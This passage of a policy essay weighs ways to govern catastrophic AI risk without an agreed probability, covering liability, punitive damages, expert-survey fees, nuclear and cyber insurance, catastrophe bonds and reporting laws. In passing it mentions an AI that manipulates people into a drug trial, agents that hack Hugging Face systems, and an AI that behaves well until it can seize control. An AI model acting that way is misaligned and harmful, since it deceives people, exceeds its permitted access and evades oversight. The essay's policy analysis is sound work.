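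Their remaining objection is that a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify the probability behind the proposal. They think governments should choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, which means a threshold of zero under the decision rule. Protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers might qualify, because it would be useful even if AI never became dangerous.

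But a government that adopts only policies of this kind has still made a judgement about the probability. If it rejects the measure with the 0.5% threshold because it costs too much, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, and nobody can challenge that figure because the government never stated it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One of their readers replied that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low, and asked why policies should not also have to help if it is high.

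This reply doesn't remove the problem of legitimacy. A government that admits its decision implies a probability still owes an explanation to the people it restricts. But it also owes one to the people it leaves exposed, because they never agreed to let a company put them at risk.

### When a warning prevents the disaster

Forecasters whose warning leads a government to prevent a catastrophe can look like alarmists afterwards, even if their probability was right when they gave it. A reassuring forecast can turn out too low if people respond by dropping their precautions.

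Forecasters can reduce confusion by saying what response they have assumed. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained the problem using an asteroid. Suppose it has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth, and people would have a 95% chance of diverting it if they tried. A forecaster who assumes they will try would put the risk at 0.5%. If officials then cancelled the attempt because 0.5% seemed low, the risk would return to 10%. To decide whether to divert the asteroid, they need to know the risk without the attempt.

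The reader doubted that anyone could define a similar baseline for AI. Companies try to make their systems do what users want because that is part of making a good product, so it is unrealistic to imagine AI becoming more capable with no work on controlling it. But a government considering a particular law can ask forecasters for the risk with the law and the risk without it. That comparison doesn't require a baseline without any safety work, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

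When forecasters are asked how a law would affect risk, the wording of the question matters. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and a law would cut the risk by a quarter either way, from 20% to 15% if AI is dangerous or from 1% to 0.75% if it is fairly safe. Frightening incidents make the law more likely to pass if AI is dangerous (80%) than if it is fairly safe (20%). A forecaster should then put the risk at about 12% if the law passes and about 5% if it does not. The law appears to more than double the risk because its passage is a sign of danger. It would be better to ask what the risk would be if the government adopted or rejected the law tomorrow, regardless of any incidents.

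### Making companies pay for harm

Another option is to make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them judge the risk. Suppose a developer believes that a $10 million precaution would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the developer would have to pay for the accident, the precaution cuts its expected liability by $25 million, so it has a reason to act without any government forecast. It probably knows more about its own systems than a regulator does.

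If the developer has only $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $5 million and is no longer worth buying. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay.

Friedman proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe it causes, its competitors should cover the rest. Each would pay a share based on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Companies would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety research. Somebody would still have to design the formula, but it would only need to rank companies by risk and wouldn't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

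One objection is that a company might take more risks if its rivals would pay for some of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the company spend everything it has before anyone else contributes. A harder problem is that the whole industry might be unable to pay. A catastrophe caused by one company's AI could also make investors abandon the other companies just when those companies owed the money.

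Courts may not make a company pay for harm even when it has the money. Law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under American negligence law, a victim must usually prove that the developer neglected some established precaution that would have prevented the harm. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a company should have built a poorly understood AI system at all.

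Weil would apply strict liability, which already makes people who use dynamite or keep tigers pay for the harm these cause, even if they were careful. Ketan Ramakrishnan, another legal scholar, offers a qualified defence of negligence law for the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. Under either rule, a court measures ordinary damages after the harm has happened, so it doesn't need to forecast a catastrophe.

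### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability does nothing about a disaster that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts. Weil therefore wants courts to act earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. He imagines a system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company would compensate them and pay punitive damages for the risk that a system with the same fault would have caused a catastrophe.

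Punitive damages for near misses can cover larger risks when near misses are more frequent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge $10 billion for each, for a total of $10 trillion. If there are only ten, the total is $100 billion, or 1% of the loss. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then be too weak, and says governments might need to approve AI systems in advance, as they do with drugs. An AI system that behaved well until it could take control would cause few near misses or none.

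A court would also need a probability. It should award $10 billion if it thought an incident had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming the $10 trillion catastrophe, but $100 million if it thought the chance was one in 100,000. The court would have records and witnesses for a particular incident, which nobody has for a forecast about 2100. But Kennedy and Bundy had excellent information about the Cuban missile crisis, and their estimates of the chance of war still differed by a factor of more than 30.

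A 2026 break-in is an example of the kind of case courts might face. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, which provides infrastructure for AI developers. Ordinary damages would cover the cost of the break-in. To set punitive damages, a court would have to decide how likely the same failure was to cause an uninsurable disaster, and the two sides' expert witnesses could easily give estimates that differ a hundredfold.

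Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises several objections to this scheme. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Smaller harms related to uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would probably vary widely and miss much of the available information. A company facing such unpredictable awards might also decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

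### A government fee set by survey

Trout proposes charging developers before any harm occurs. Anyone training an AI system above a certain size would have to buy insurance from the government, for a fee that rises with the expected damage. If the estimated chance of a $1 trillion disaster were one in 10,000, the fee for that risk would be $100 million. If the estimate rose to one in 1,000, the fee would be $1 billion.

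The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, most of them independent but some employed by the developers. Experts would be asked, for example, how likely a system trained with a given amount of computing is to cause a particular disaster within a given time. Their answers would be scored with Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. A developer would like to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting its fee. Developers might still agree to understate one another's risks, so Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers.

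The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. He recommends a formula called quadratic financing, under which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one company gives $10 million, the project gets no extra money, but if ten companies give $1 million each, it receives $100 million in total. This encourages companies to fund research that helps everyone but that each would otherwise prefer to leave to its rivals.

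The fee depends directly on the probability that forecasters have trouble estimating. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', so a fee based on such answers could vary about eightfold depending on which group was asked. Bayesian truth serum can't show which group is right.

Even if the survey overestimated every developer's risk tenfold, a safer developer would still pay less than a more dangerous one, so each would still have a reason to improve. The error would mainly affect how many companies could afford to train new systems. The scheme, which Trout calls insurance, would work as a tax on the risk of extinction, since the government could not pay anyone after an extinction either.

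### Nuclear liability since 1957

The United States has had a liability scheme for another catastrophic risk, nuclear accidents, for almost seventy years. In the 1950s, electricity companies were largely unwilling to build nuclear power plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, made clear who was liable, capped liability and provided government support for losses the insurance did not cover. Insurers pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers, which still covers damage to the public from meltdowns and large releases of radiation.

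The nuclear insurance pool inspects and rates each plant, and can charge more if it finds problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that these ratings agree to some extent with the nuclear regulator's reports and with a safety index kept by the industry. The government's fees worked much less well because they were a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power output, so once the plant was built, running it more safely did not lower the operator's fee.

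Trout also credits the insurers with a better forecast than the *Reactor Safety Study*'s. A 1981 analysis found that their premiums implied a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years, compared with the study's estimate of once every 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

The longer record is less favourable to the insurers. A rate of one in 400 reactor-years implies about 50 core meltdowns in the 20,000 reactor-years up to the mid-2020s, but there were five. By that count, the insurers' figure was ten times too high and Rasmussen's was five times too low. The comparison is not quite fair to either, because reactors have become safer and "serious accident" can include events smaller than a meltdown. Premiums also include a margin for costs, profit and uncertainty, so the insurers may have expected fewer accidents than their prices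 implied.

Their premiums also contain no information about the largest disasters. The pool pays only up to a fixed limit, which after inflation is not much higher than in 1957, so it has never had to estimate how likely an accident is to cost ten or a hundred times as much. Weil thinks capping liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because a company has no financial reason to worry about damage above the cap.

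*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) attributes much of a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants to insurers. The government also tightened its safety rules during this period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement insurers caused. Weil says the combination of rules and liability almost entirely stifled the development of nuclear power. He does not think the same approach would suit AI, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe.

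### Private insurers

By 2025 Trout was working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps provide insurance for AI, though he says it did not fund his research. He proposes that a few leading developers each be required to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. They could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would have little independence. From conversations with insurers, he expects that a few would sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of that amount a year, but that hardly anyone would offer much more than $500 million.

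He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government could force insurance companies to create a joint pool. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would have a strong reason to study the risk and demand better safeguards. Even so, $2 billion would cover only about one eight-thousandth of the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

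Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect insurers to do much less for safety, because of what happened with cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow, in the hope that insurers would learn which protections worked and charge less to companies that used them. The market grew, but insurers struggled to get good data because many attacks went unreported and hackers kept changing their methods. They relied on questionnaires that could not show whether a company had set up its protections properly. Most ended up pricing cover by a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower its premium.

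Schwarcz and Wolff think AI will be even harder to insure. Insurers have little information about the harm it has caused, the technology changes quickly, and testing a system takes expertise that most insurers lack. Many businesses also rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers would probably exclude the worst risks from their policies, as they have with some cyberattacks.

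Trout replies that even crude prices can be useful. Premiums that rise with the size of a company's operations discourage it from releasing systems too widely or too quickly. This would reduce the total risk, but it would not reward a developer for making each system safer, which is the effect Schwarcz and Wolff doubt.

He also argues that insurers have priced cyberattacks well overall. In 2017 they paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected, even though the NotPetya attack alone cost them about $3 billion. This shows that they charged enough to make a profit, but not that their customers became more secure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives better evidence of that, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in) standard in many industries. Trout adds that insurers now scan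 customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire.

Experts also disagree about whether a market for AI insurance can work. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports an assessment that generative AI failed three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable, and struggled with five more. The biggest problem was that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries are exaggerated, because cyber insurance also began small and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. Both could be right, since a large market for insuring everyday AI losses could develop without any insurer covering catastrophes.

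Insurers have done worst with disasters they had not thought about. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price per dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold.

### Catastrophe bonds

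A developer that can't find an insurer could try to get cover from investors. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them a high return every year. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the fund pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond ends. Daniel Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he could benefit if such a market developed.

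Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund each year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want another four to six times that amount on top, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. Five developers paying $10 million each a year could therefore support about $350 million to $500 million of cover in total.

The 2% is an assumption, and the rest of the calculation depends on it. If investors expected to lose only 0.5% a year, the same $50 million would buy between $1.4 billion and $2 billion of cover. A wrong figure would be slow to correct from experience. By the rule of three, one bond would have to run for about 150 years without a loss, or five bonds for 30 years, to give good evidence against a 2% yearly chance of losing the whole fund.

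To encourage safety, the annual payment would include a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's practices. Developers would have to publish information about risks and let outsiders audit them. As with Trout's government fee, safer companies could pay less even if nobody knew the probability of a disaster, as long as the index ranked the companies correctly.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. Payment after a court decision would be accurate but slow. Payment after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event is hard to define. One reader asked, for example, what would happen if the money was in the name of a person whom the AI controlled. Basing payment on total industry losses would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but careful companies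 would then share the cost of a careless company's failures.

Another reader objected that the catastrophes people worry about most would leave no courts, measurements or industry. Like betting markets, the bonds fail for extinction because nobody would be left to collect. At most, they could provide a market estimate of the risk of disasters that leave the financial system working, and even that estimate would be hard to interpret. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But they say investors might also stay away because the definition of a disaster was vague, or because they would lose money on the bonds just as their technology shares were falling.

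### Writing the scenarios before pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem insurers faced in 2001: people can't put a probability on a disaster nobody has imagined. The paper proposes that one team regularly write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

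The US government already has insurers do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and worker injuries if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which disasters happen at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is the average rate multiplied by the average loss. A scenario with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and a cost of $50 billion would add $50 million a year. They argue that including such scenarios would make estimates more complete than using only past disasters. Writing the scenarios could also reduce exaggerated fears,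 because writers would have to explain how an unlikely disaster would unfold.

The process could help people find branches like those overlooked in the fault-tree experiment. But the underwriters would have no more data than other forecasters on how often an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon, so their probabilities would still be judgements. Vivid details might also make a story seem more likely, although every detail makes it less likely. An attack in Atlanta on a Tuesday can't be more probable than an attack somewhere in the United States. An underwriter who prices one story therefore also has to decide how many similar stories it represents.

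Scenarios could be useful even without probabilities. If ten scenarios all depend on an AI company failing to notice that someone has copied its model, better security would help in all ten. A government could compare the cost of that security with the cost of other precautions before agreeing on how likely any of the scenarios is.

### Laws that need no agreed probability

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards, and protects whistleblowers. Legislators could pass it without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. Having to publish safeguards gives a company a reason to adopt them, and may make it harder for the company to claim ignorance if something goes wrong.

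Even a reporting law is worth having only if the chance of disaster is above some threshold, although that threshold can be very low. If the law costs $100 million in total and removes 1% of the risk of a $16 trillion disaster, the threshold is about 0.06%.

The incentive may also be small. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the Act, unlike a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm, and that it caps fines at $1 million. A company that could save $10 million by breaking the rules would need some other reason to obey them, such as its reputation or the fear of stricter laws.

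Two model bills that the Future of Life Institute wrote for state legislatures to consider would make AI companies liable for harm. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability on leading developers for catastrophes that their models cause. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Neither bill needs an agreed forecast, because courts would assess the harm afterwards. But a company can't pay more than it has, so covering the largest disasters would still require insurance or an advance charge, and setting either one requires an estimate of the risk.

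Audits could avoid that problem by checking what a company does before anything goes wrong. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The certifiers would need standards for safe practice, but they would not need to estimate the probability of catastrophe. But a developer that met a weak standard could lose much of its financial reason to do better, so the plan depends on standards that require at least as much care as the threat of a lawsuit would encourage.

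Schwarcz and Wolff argue that governments should require audits, tests and reports of harm without offering anything in exchange. They warn against waiting for insurers to collect the information. California first required companies to report stolen personal data in 2002, but Congress didn't pass a law to collect reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022. If governments start collecting reports earlier for AI, courts and insurers will also have a count of near misses, which they would need to set punitive damages and premiums.
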